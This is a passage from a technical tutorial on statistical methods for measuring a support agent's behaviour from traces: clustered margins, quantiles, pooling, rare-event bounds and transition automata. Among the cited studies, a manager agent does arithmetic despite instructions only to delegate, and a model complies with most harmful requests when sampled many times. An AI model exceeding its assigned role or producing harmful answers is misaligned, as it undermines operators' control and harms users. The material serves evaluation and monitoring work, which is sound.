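Collecting for longer hardly helps. Eight weeks of traffic from the same 200 shops would raise the effective sample size only to about 3,820, and no amount of traffic from those shops could raise it above 200/0.05 = 4,000. Four weeks from 400 shops would raise it to about 7,300.

The wider margin is right if the operator wants to know how the agent behaves for shops like these, including future clients. For these 200 shops alone, differences between shops add no error, and the margin returns to about 0.25 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has wider intervals. The specification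 should state whether its margins apply to the current shops only or to all similar shops.

#### The clustered bootstrap

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average when observations come in groups. For every pair of observations in a group, it multiplies their deviations from the average and adds up the products, so the operator doesn't have to estimate ρ. The grouped standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

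Miller considers resampling methods unnecessary for simple averages. But a specification also contains quantiles and weighted rates, and for those the clustered bootstrap is the most practical method:

1. Draw 200 shops at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the sessions of each shop drawn and compute the figure of interest.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
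4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

Drawing sessions instead of shops would give the narrow interval again. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, and with only ten shops the interval would probably be too narrow.

#### Choosing the independent unit

The grouping is less obvious when agents affect each other. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model stay independent after they talk. In each run, eight copies filled in a short personality questionnaire, discussed a budget for 30 rounds and filled it in again. Their answers changed more than those of copies that received the same briefings without a discussion, although the questionnaire was unrelated to the budget. Eight agents that have talked to each other therefore count as one observation.

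Whether we count agents or runs can change a conclusion. In one scenario, the researchers compared copies that had been briefed and had talked with copies that had done neither. Counting agents gave a p-value of 0.002, while counting runs (eight against three) gave 0.0545, just above the usual threshold. Part of the gap arose because the two analyses used different tests. The main comparison, which held the briefings fixed, was also significant when counting runs.

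For the support agent, the resampling unit should contain everything that sessions share. If the agent keeps notes on each shop and reads them in later sessions, the shop is still the right unit. If all the shops share one set of notes, a mistake in them can affect sessions at every shop, so resampling shops will understate the uncertainty.

Events that affect every shop at once, such as a courier strike, cause the same problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations over several releases. For a typical category, the rate varied more within one release than between neighbouring ones, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. So an operator should also plot each rate by week before trusting a margin of error that accounts only for differences between shops.

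### Cost, length and latency

Escalation is a yes-or-no feature, so one rate describes it. Cost, length and latency need a description of the whole distribution, because a few very long runs can dominate the average. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 coding-agent sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. At list prices, the average session cost $9.70, but the median was $0.61, and the most expensive 1% cost $178 or more. The 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools.

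The median alone is not enough either. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.7 million model requests on a platform for general-purpose agents. Tasks started by users and tasks started automatically both had a median of two requests, but the 99th percentile was 39 for user-started tasks and 16 for automatic ones. Across the platform, 5% of sessions accounted for 56% of requests.

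Suppose that 99% of the support agent's sessions cost 2 cents each, and that in the other 1% the agent gets stuck in a loop and spends $5. The average is 7 cents, though no session costs 7 cents. If loops become twice as common, the average rises to 12 cents, while the median and the 95th percentile both stay at 2 cents. The average is still the right figure for a budget, since multiplying it by the number of sessions gives the total bill, but it is hard to estimate from a small sample. A sample of 1,000 sessions would include only about ten loops, and the 95% margin of error on the average would be about 3 cents.

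#### Quantiles with intervals

A specification can give the median, the 90th and the 99th percentile of each numerical feature, by request type. To get an interval for a quantile, the operator sorts the sessions and works out how far the quantile's position could be off by chance. For the quantile q in n independent sessions, the position is

nq ± 1.96 · √(nq(1 − q)).

When 40,000 sessions are sorted from lowest to highest latency, the 95th percentile is at position 38,000, plus or minus 85, so the interval runs from the latency at position 37,915 to the latency at position 38,085. If latency had the same design effect as escalation, the range would widen to plus or minus 283 positions. The clustered bootstrap accounts for clustering without any assumption about the correlation.

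The agent's latency should exclude time spent waiting for the user, such as the two hours the jacket's owner took to send a photograph. The operator should also record model time and tool time separately, because a slow order database can increase latency while the agent's behaviour stays the same. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) timed ten agent applications, and in half of them most of the running time went to tools, searches and other components outside the language model.

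#### Mixtures

A long-tailed distribution is often a mixture of different kinds of run. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that the 95th percentile of latency was up to 6.6 times the median, mainly because some agents made no progress but kept calling models and tools. In such cases it is more useful to report the share of stuck runs as a behaviour feature and describe the cost of the other runs separately. In the example above, the doubling of loops would then show up directly as a rise from 1% to 2%.

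The amount refunded is zero in many sessions and varies in the rest, so the operator can report the share of sessions with a refund and the distribution of amounts among those. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) similarly splits benchmark scores into whether a run succeeded and how well it scored if it did. It also reports the undivided figures, because selecting runs by their outcome can bias a comparison. For example, if a new prompt stopped the agent from paying small refunds, the average among sessions with a refund would rise even though no customer received more.

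### Request types with few sessions

The 4,000 sessions in "everything else" probably contain dozens of smaller types. Suppose 20 of these sessions are questions about gift cards, and the agent escalated 8 of them. The raw escalation rate is 40%, but the 95% interval is roughly 20% to 60%. The operator could instead use the whole group's rate of 20%, but that would ignore the limited evidence from the gift card sessions.

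Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It moves each type's rate towards the group's rate, and moves small types further than large ones. If a type has K escalations in N sessions and the group's rate is μ, a simple version of the estimate is

(K + κμ) / (N + κ),

where κ acts like a number of extra sessions with the group's average behaviour. Its size depends on how much the types really differ. If their true rates have a standard deviation τ, then κ = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1. With μ = 20% and τ = 8 points, κ is 24.

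| Sessions | Escalated | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% | 11% |
| 400 | 160 | 40% | 39% |

The operator estimates τ from the data by measuring how much more the raw rates vary than they would by chance alone. If the types hardly differ, κ becomes large and every estimate moves close to 20%. If they differ a lot, the estimates stay near the raw rates.

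Mixed models apply the same idea to several groupings at once, such as request types and shops. Keller and colleagues used them to analyse 22 language models on three benchmarks, treating each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution. According to the summary of their work in NIST's *New Report*, their intervals were narrower than those from simpler methods but depend on more assumptions.

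Pooling mainly assumes that, before seeing the data, the operator has no reason to expect one type to differ from the others. This assumption would fail for legal threats if the agent's instructions tell it to escalate them all. With 20 escalations in 20 sessions, the pooled estimate would be 56%, even though the agent always escalates. The operator should exclude types with special instructions from the pool, and the specification should include the raw counts next to the pooled rates.

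### Behaviours that are rare or never seen

Suppose the operator worries that the agent might give one customer another customer's address, and finds no case in 40,000 sessions. The true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no case in N sessions is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound of p ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. For 40,000 sessions, the bound is 7.5 per 100,000, or three cases in four weeks.

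Dependence weakens this bound considerably.

| How sessions within a shop are related | Effective sample size | Upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40,000 | 7.5 |
| Correlation of 0.05 | 3,650 | 82 |
| All of a shop's sessions leak, or none do | 200 | 1,500 |

The operator can't tell from the traces which row applies, because there are no cases whose grouping could be examined. The correlation measured for escalation is only a guess at the correlation for leaks. If the likely cause is a fault in one shop's order database, the true bound is nearer the last row. The bound also assumes perfect detection. If the judge catches only half of the leaks, the bound doubles.

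An audit for unknown behaviours puts an even weaker upper bound on their rates. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled responses, the smallest rate they could rule out was 2.9 per 100,000, compared with 0.4 per 100,000 under the rule of three. With 40,000 independent sessions, the same assumptions give 50 per 100,000.

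#### Smoothing zero counts

Some calculations fail if a rate is exactly zero. Williams and colleagues, for example, measured forecast errors as the ratio between the predicted and the actual rate. To keep the ratios finite, they used Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces K/N with

(K + ½) / (N + 1).

This adds half a session with the behaviour and half a session without it, so no cases in 40,000 sessions becomes an estimated 1.25 per 100,000. The estimate is the average rate under a standard prior distribution that favours values near 0% and 100%, so it can't replace the upper bound.

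Smoothed rates also shouldn't be used to rank small types. Smoothing gives 2.4% for no cases in 20 sessions, almost 2,000 times the figure for no cases in 40,000, and the difference comes entirely from the number of sessions.

#### Oversampling the risky inputs

Before a release, the new version has no production traffic, so the operator has to replay recorded requests (with a simulated payment tool, to avoid moving real money). If a behaviour occurs five times in 100,000 sessions, 20,000 replays of randomly chosen sessions would produce one case on average. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling inputs likely to produce the behaviour, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling.

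Suppose leaks seem most likely for gift orders, where the order record contains two people's details. These make up 400 of the 40,000 sessions. The operator replays each of them 25 times and finds 50 leaks in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.5%. Another 10,000 replays, one for each of 10,000 ordinary sessions, produce none. Weighting both groups by their share of the traffic gives

0.01 × 0.5% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.005%,

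or 5 per 100,000. The estimate for gift orders rests on 50 cases instead of one, although 25 runs of one order are not 25 independent sessions. But by the rule of three, ordinary sessions could still add up to 30 per 100,000. Oversampling gives a precise total only if the operator has guessed correctly where the risk is, or also spends enough runs on the rest.

The operator can also make the behaviour itself more likely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity so that it produced harmful answers more often, and drew k answers from this altered model. Each answer xᵢ then received a weight equal to its probability under the original model, p(xᵢ), divided by its probability under the altered one, q(xᵢ):

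rate = (1/k) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · hᵢ,

where hᵢ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often counts for a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, so 500 answers were enough to measure rates of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which operators who rent a model don't have, and the experiments covered single answers, not runs with tools.

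Their results also show that sampling one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, but complied at least once with 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request. Harmless-looking changes of wording also mattered, in one case raising the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

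#### Extrapolating from the tail

If a behaviour is too rare to appear in tests, the operator can measure how close the riskiest requests come to it and extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability p that one response to a given request shows the behaviour. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For many distributions, the share S of requests that score above ψ follows a simple law at the top end:

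log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of requests expected in deployment. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a leak probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻³. This tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by a quarter, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase does the same. The riskiest of 10,000 would then have a probability of 10⁻²·²⁵, about 1 in 180, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 50.

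Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 requests, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. This is precise enough to decide whether a behaviour deserves attention, but not to put a rate in a specification. The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. It also needs the probability of the behaviour for each request, which takes thousands of replays to estimate if the probability is small. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided these replays by computing the probability of one specific harmful text directly from the model. Angell and colleagues used their weighted estimates instead, and predicted the worst cases in 70% of a set of rephrased requests from the other 30%.

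*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behavior using only a model's answers. To estimate how often answers become extremely long, the method keeps the prompts with the longest answers, generates similar prompts whose answers also exceed that length, and repeats. If each stage keeps the top 10%, the probability of an answer exceeding the third stage's cutoff is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. As few as 200 answers were enough. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. The results are better suited to comparing models.

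### Variation between requests and within one request

An agent that escalates 15% of refund requests might escalate each request with a probability of 15%, or it might always escalate the same 15%, such as those above a certain amount, and never the rest. The two look identical in production traces, because almost every request occurs once. Customers would notice the difference, because in the first case a customer who is refused can ask again and have another 15% chance of escalation.

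The total variance of a feature is the sum of the two sources:

total variance = variance between requests + average variance within a request.

In a benchmark example from NIST's summary, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. On the table problems, their scores varied less when they answered the same question repeatedly, but more from question to question.

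To separate the two sources, the operator needs repeated runs of the same input, and two runs per input are enough. Suppose the operator replays 600 random refund requests twice each, and the agent's two decisions differ for 61 of them (10.2%). If a request has probability x of being escalated, two runs differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the variance within that request. The average variance within a request is therefore half of 10.2%, or 0.051. With an overall escalation rate of 15%, the total variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, which leaves 0.077 between requests. About 60% of the variation therefore comes from differences between requests and 40% from the agent's randomness. The number of differing pairs would have been about 153 if every request had the same 15% chance of escalation, and zero if the request fully determined the decision.

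For numerical features such as the number of tool calls, analysis of variance gives the same share, called the intraclass correlation. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) ran a coding agent three times on each of 26 engineering tasks and used the formula

ICC = (MS_task − MS_error) / (MS_task + (K − 1) · MS_error),

where K is the number of runs per task, MS_task measures how much the task averages differ, and MS_error measures the variation that neither the task nor the run explains.

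#### How many runs per request

With n requests and K runs of each, the variance of the estimated overall rate is

(variance between requests + variance within a request / K) / n.

Repeating a run reduces only the second term, while adding a request reduces both. With a total of 1,200 replays, using some for repeats therefore makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise than using them all for new requests.

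| Design | Margin on the 15% rate | Separates the two sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 requests, one run each | ± 2.0 points | No |
| 600 requests, two runs each | ± 2.6 points | Yes |
| 300 requests, four runs each | ± 3.4 points | Yes |

Running each request more times is useful if the operator wants to know which requests the agent tends to escalate, for example to select test cases. A common target is that 80% of the variance between the requests' averages should reflect real differences. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) calculates the number of runs needed from a small pilot, as four times the variance within requests divided by the variance between them. For the support agent, that is 4 × 0.051/0.077, which rounds up to three runs. In one of Żatuchin's datasets on brand recommendations, one or two runs were enough. In another, with only five wordings of one question, the data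 were too uncertain to determine a number. Both results favour a pilot over a standard number. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the method, and had to withdraw an earlier version's fixed numbers of runs because they came from synthetic data.

The replays should use the production settings. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, makes runs more alike, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being measured. Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove the randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs from six coding agents (three models, each in two harnesses) and found that scores from single runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even at a temperature of zero.

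Repeated runs are much more valuable when the operator compares two versions of an agent on the same requests. A request that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so differences between requests largely cancel out. Most of the remaining noise is the agents' own randomness, which averaging over repeated runs reduces. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over several runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

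## Modelling the order in which an agent acts

Rates and averages describe how often an agent does something, but they leave out the order. Compare two refund sessions:

- `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `reply`
- `lookup_order`, `issue_refund`, `check_policy`, `reply`

Both sessions contain the same four actions, once each. In the second, the agent checks the customer's eligibility only after paying. An operator who suspects this can write a rule for it, like the one requiring the check to come before any payment, which lowered the check rate from 94% to 92%. A model of order also covers sequences that nobody thought to write a rule for.

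The order of actions can also determine whether a task succeeds. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a task from the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench, in which a customer would rather exchange a pair of boots than return them. One agent started with the return, which changed the status of the customer's order and blocked the exchange. The other made the exchange first and passed.

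Counting whole sequences is rarely practical, because most occur only once. Cho and colleagues found that 82% of 2,000 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent followed a path that no other run did. The usual solution is to model transitions between consecutive steps, which recur far more often.

### Building an automaton

Cho and colleagues build their finite-state model, or automaton, from traces in four steps. Take five sessions of the support agent:

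| Sessions | Activity sequence |
|---|---|
| 2 | `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `reply` |
| 2 | `lookup_order`, `reply` |
| 1 | `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `reply`, `issue_refund`, `reply` |

The last one is the jacket owner's session, in which the agent asks for a photograph before it pays.

1. **Extract the activities.** A program turns each message into one symbol. It uses the tool's name if the message contains a tool call, then looks for an action tag or a command, and otherwise falls back on who sent the message and what type of content it has. The table above keeps only the agent's own steps.
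2. **Build a prefix tree.** Sessions share a branch for as long as they are identical and split where they first differ. The five sessions give a tree with nine nodes, including the root. The tree can reproduce only the observed sequences and their beginnings.
3. **Merge by last activity.** All nodes that the same activity leads to become one state. This leaves a starting state and one state for each of the four activities. Loops now appear, because a reply can lead to a refund and a refund to a reply.
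4. **Remove rare transitions.** A transition that occurred exactly once is dropped, unless it is the only way out of its state.

| Transition | Occurrences | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| start → `lookup_order` | 5 | Yes |
| `lookup_order` → `check_policy` | 3 | Yes |
| `lookup_order` → `reply` | 2 | Yes |
| `check_policy` → `issue_refund` | 2 | Yes |
| `check_policy` → `reply` | 1 | No |
| `issue_refund` → `reply` | 3 | Yes |
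| `reply` → `issue_refund` | 1 | Yes, as the only way out of `reply` |

The finished automaton has two faults. It can't replay the jacket owner's session, because step 4 removed the transition from the check to the request for a photograph. It also permits the sequence `lookup_order`, `reply`, `issue_refund`, `reply`, which issues a refund without a check. None of the five sessions does this. Merging created the path by joining the start of an order-status session to the end of the jacket owner's.

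More data would fix the first fault, because requests for a photograph would occur many times in 12,000 refund sessions, but it would not fix the second. However, the same merging also makes the automaton useful, because the automaton can replay a new session as long as each pair of neighbouring steps has occurred before.

### Transition probabilities and surprise

The automaton so far shows only which steps can follow which. To add probabilities, Cho and colleagues count how often activity a follows state q, written C(q, a), and compute

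P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α) / (Σ C(q, a′) + α|A|),

where the sum runs over all activities a′, |A| is the number of activities, and α is usually 1. Adding 1 to every count keeps a step that has never occurred from having a probability of zero.

The surprise of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), measured in bits. A step with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Suppose the operator examines 1,000 steps that came straight after `check_policy`.

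| Next step | Occurrences | Smoothed probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | 800 | 0.797 | 0.33 bits |
| `escalate` | 150 | 0.150 | 2.7 bits |
| `reply` | 50 | 0.051 | 4.3 bits |
| `lookup_order` | 0 | 0.001 | 10 bits |
| `check_policy` | 0 | 0.001 | 10 bits |

An operator can score each session by the average or highest surprise across its steps, then sort thousands of sessions by that score and read the strangest first.

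Surprise measures how unusual a step is, not how wrong. If the agent escalates a legal threat after the check, as instructed, the step has a surprise of 2.7 bits. If it pays a refund after the check returned "not eligible", the surprise is 0.33 bits, unless the operator has given the two results of the check separate symbols.

The surprisal of an unseen step also rises with the number of observations in its state, from about 6.7 bits after 100 observations to 10 bits after 1,000 and 13.3 bits after 10,000. A fixed threshold of 8 bits would therefore never flag an unseen step in a state with only 100 observations.

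The model needs an explicit "end" activity to represent sessions that stop too early. Cho and colleagues report that cutting off the end of a trace does not affect its replay, because the automaton accepts every beginning of a valid sequence. If the operator adds "end" to every session, stopping straight after `issue_refund`, without a message to the customer, becomes a transition from `issue_refund` to "end" with its own probability.

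### Results on twelve public datasets

Cho and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets with between 184 and 8,337 traces each. The datasets cover coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, customer service and safety tests. The automata had 7 to 43 states. Replay fitness, the average share of a trace's steps that the automaton can follow, was at least 0.997 on traces not used to build the automata.

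These figures are less impressive than they look. The number of states is always one more than the number of activities, so it reflects how finely somebody defined the activities. High fitness requires only that neighbouring pairs of steps have occurred before, and an automaton that allowed any sequence of steps would score 1.

The tests with altered traces are more informative. The automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones in the datasets tested. They were weaker on traces with one step deleted, rejecting 80%, 77% and 61% of them in the three customer-service datasets. A skipped eligibility check is a deletion of this kind, so a replay test alone would be a poor way to find it.

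Probabilities add a lot of information. Across five datasets, the average surprise per step was 2.44 bits given only how common each activity is, and 0.93 bits given the current state. Part of this gain arises because a tool's result nearly always follows a tool call, as it did after every `get_order_details` call in the retail data. An operator who keeps only the agent's own steps should expect a smaller gain.

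#### Predicting failure

The researchers also used the automata to predict which runs would fail. For each state, they measured how often a run visited it, how long the messages there were and how many errors occurred. They added several surprise scores and trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes. They evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across eight datasets of real runs.

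Order alone contributed less than this suggests. For SWE-agent, comparing each run's probability under the transitions of successful runs with its probability under those of failed runs gave an AUROC of 0.63. A classifier with the other measurements for each state reached 0.81. Replay fitness scored about 0.5, which is chance level.

A simple monitor that stopped SWE-agent runs for looping, on average a third of the way through, predicted failure with an F1 score of 0.904. However, 84% of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. For an agent that rarely fails, the operator would need many more labelled sessions, and false alarms would matter more.

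#### How many traces the automaton needs

Suppose the true process has r transitions, and each appears in a trace with probability at least p_min. The chance that N independent traces all miss a given transition is at most (1 − p_min)^N, which is less than e^(−N·p_min). The chance that they miss any of the r transitions is at most r times that. To keep it below δ, the operator needs

N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p_min.

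With 51 transitions, a minimum probability of 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 693 traces.

The bound guarantees only that each transition occurs at least once. Step 4 deletes most transitions that occur exactly once, so each must occur at least twice to ensure that it is kept. This raises the requirement to more than 900 traces. Estimating the probabilities takes even more data.

Rarer transitions also need proportionally more traces. The support agent has at most 30 transitions (five from the start and five from each activity). If its 40,000 sessions carry as much information as 3,650 independent ones, as they did for escalation, the bound covers only transitions that appear in at least 0.18% of sessions. A behaviour that affects one customer in 10,000 is far below that threshold.

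Most of the twelve datasets consist of tasks that researchers selected, so their transition probabilities depend on that selection. None is traffic from a single operator. The datasets show that the method can describe many kinds of agent compactly, but an operator has to estimate the probabilities from their own sessions.

### Models that keep more of the history

An automaton merged by last activity has a memory of one step. Other methods define their states differently and so capture other things.

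| Method | What a state represents | What it can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by last activity | The most recent step | Which steps follow which |
| Alergia | Histories that continue in similar ways | Longer dependencies, if they are common enough |
| Hidden Markov model | An unobserved phase of the work | Phases in which the agent uses several tools |
| Markov chain for reachability | Facts that an expert has chosen | The chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state |
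| Process and causal discovery | A tool call by a particular agent | Where runs split, and which calls depend on others |

**Alergia** also starts with a prefix tree, but merges two nodes only if a statistical test finds no clear difference in what follows them. It could therefore keep a reply after a check separate from a reply without one, if refunds follow the two at different rates. Keeping such cases separate produces more states, with fewer observations in each. In the comparison by Cho and colleagues, Alergia needed up to six times as many states for similar fitness, and mostly predicted failure less well. Huang and colleagues changed the test so that it merges histories with a similar risk of failure. Their automata had between 5 and 32 states on average, and retained about 91% of the predictive performance of the neural network they accompanied.

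**Hidden Markov models** assume that the agent moves through phases that the trace doesn't record, and that each phase makes some activities more likely. For example, a phase of gathering evidence might include lookups, checks and requests for photographs. With the same number of states, these models had similar fitness to the automata. But the phases are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what each one means before it can go in a specification.

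#### The probability of reaching an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, to estimate whether a run will become unsafe. An expert first defines the states with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. These facts can record something that happened many steps earlier.

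For the support agent, the fact could be whether it has checked eligibility yet. Suppose that in an unchecked refund session, the next step leaves things as they are 50% of the time, is a check 45% of the time, is a refund 3% of the time and is an escalation 2% of the time. If a check or an escalation removes the danger, the probability h of an eventual unchecked refund satisfies

h = 0.5h + 0.03,

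so h = 6%. The monitor repeats such a calculation after every step and intervenes if the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In this example, the risk stays at 6% until the session leaves the unchecked state, so the operator would need to add facts that separate dangerous sessions from ordinary ones, such as whether the agent has already promised a refund.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues estimate the chain's probabilities from counts, which they smooth by adding a constant to the count of each possible transition. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero. For example, a car that has crashed cannot reach its destination. In tests with a household agent, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent also completed 20% fewer tasks.

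Two points limit *ProbGuard*'s use in a specification. By default, it samples inputs uniformly, so its probabilities describe real traffic only if the operator changes the sampling. It also depends heavily on the expert's facts. When Cho and colleagues replaced these with plain activity names, *ProbGuard*'s AUROC for failure was 0.53 to 0.72 on five datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own method. The replacement removed *ProbGuard*'s main strength, but many operators would also start without an expert's facts.

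### Repeated runs of one request

Running one request many times, which separates the agent's own randomness from differences between customers, can also show at which steps the runs split.

In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) at IBM modelled the order in which a calculator made of three agents acts. They ran it 290 times on the same expression, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. They then applied process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs, and causal discovery, which uses the timing of the calls to infer which ones depend on others.

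The process map showed occasional calls to a tool for evaluating parentheses, although the sum has none. The logs showed that the model had added parentheses itself. The causal map showed that the manager agent did arithmetic in most runs, although its instructions told it only to delegate. Explicitly giving the manager an empty list of tools reduced the problem, but the manager stopped only after the researchers also tightened the wording of the task and its role.

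For each split, the researchers asked a language model whether the agents' instructions called for it. If they did, the split counted as intended by the developer, and otherwise as accidental variation. The only worked example shows that this step is fragile. In it, either the calculator or the manager did the addition after the division. The model cited an instruction to add after dividing as grounds for the split, but that instruction did not specify which agent should add.

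Fournier and colleagues also calculated how many runs need to reach a split. To estimate a branch's share of these runs to within 5 percentage points, they needed 157 and had 122. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one run take a branch whose true share is 1%, they needed about 298. The total number of runs has to be larger, because only those that reach the split count.

The study covers one toy application and one sum. The operator of the support agent could replay a few dozen typical requests in the same way and compare the splits within each request with those in production.

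### A test case from 347 production traces

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, analysed 347 traces from eight days of real use of DunCrew, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer. The study reduces every step to one of four letters: X for exploring (e.g. reading a file), E for executing (e.g. writing one), P for planning and V for verifying. The transition probabilities were:

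| From | To explore | To execute | To plan | To verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 57.2% | 23.0% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Execute | 20.1% | 68.0% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Plan | 56.8% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| Verify | 39.1% | 19.5% | 40.2% | 1.1% |

Deng concludes from the 2.1% that the agent almost never verifies its work, but the matrix covers only consecutive steps, so that figure leaves out verification that came after a pause to plan. Most verification steps came straight after planning, and the study's rules generally count a step as verification only if it follows an earlier write or an error. So when the agent verified its work, it had often stopped to plan first. Verification was still rare, at 3.3% of all steps.

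The main finding about order, reported by Deng, is that plan-explore-plan is the only three-step pattern with a significantly lower success rate.

| Traces | Number | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With plan-explore-plan | 42 | 7 | 16.7% |
| Without it | 305 | 19 | 6.2% |
| All | 347 | 26 | 7.5% |

The reported drop of 10.4 percentage points is the difference between the first two rows. The study describes it as a comparison with the overall rate, but that difference would be 9.2 points. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.026 for these two rows. With one fewer failure among the 42, the p-value would be about 0.10.

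That would be weak evidence even if this had been the only pattern tested. Four letters can form 64 three-step patterns. If we count only the 15 most common and treat them as independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.026 or lower even if none of them mattered. A standard correction for 15 tests would require a p-value below 0.0033. Deng estimates that reliable analysis of three-step patterns needs about 1,500 traces.

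After the first 101 traces, Deng switched on a system that warned the agent when it explored for too long or planned too late, so the other 246 come from a different configuration. The pattern had also already stood out in an initial set of 92 traces, which seem to be part of the 347, so the test isn't independent of the traces that suggested the pattern.

Finally, plan-explore-plan may predict failure only because failed traces contain more planning, whatever the order of the steps. Planning made up 23.4% of steps in failed traces and 11.9% in successful ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A trace with more planning will tend to contain the pattern more often even if its steps are in random order. The letter for planning also covers reflection after an error, so the extra planning may result from trouble rather than cause it. To test whether order matters, the operator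 could shuffle the steps within each trace many times and check whether the pattern predicts failure better in the real order than in the shuffled ones.

Deng applied the same letters to 2,000 public SWE-agent runs, but the pattern could not occur because that agent has no separate planning steps. The runs do support the value of verifying, since successful ones went from editing to verifying 54% of the time, compared with 28% for unsuccessful ones.

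### What a map of transitions leaves out

#### Sequences that never occurred

Traces record what the agent did but contain no examples of what it cannot do. Gold proved in 1967 that, for broad classes of languages, no method can always identify the right language from valid examples alone, however many there are. An automaton that permits too much never conflicts with a valid example, so such examples can't rule it out. Cho and colleagues therefore claim only to recover the observed transitions, not the process that generated them. If no session of the support agent pays the same refund twice, its traces can't show whether a double payment is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

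#### Dependencies across several steps

A model that uses only the previous step gives the same probability of a refund after `reply` whether or not the agent checked eligibility earlier. The average uncertainty about the next step can make this look harmless, because a dependency that matters in 1% of sessions hardly affects it. For SWE-agent, knowing the previous step roughly halved that average, from 2.16 to 1.06 bits, while knowing the previous two lowered it only to 0.80.

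Lengthening the memory for every step would leave few examples of each history, so it is better to add only the fact that matters, for example by splitting `reply` into replies before and after a check. Huang and colleagues did something similar by combining their automaton with a rule that an agent should read data between any two changes. Runs in one state of the automaton had an average failure risk of 13.8% over the next three steps. Among these runs, the risk was 9.8% for those that had complied with the rule, 15.8% for those that still had to read and 30.8% for those that had broken it.

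#### Arguments

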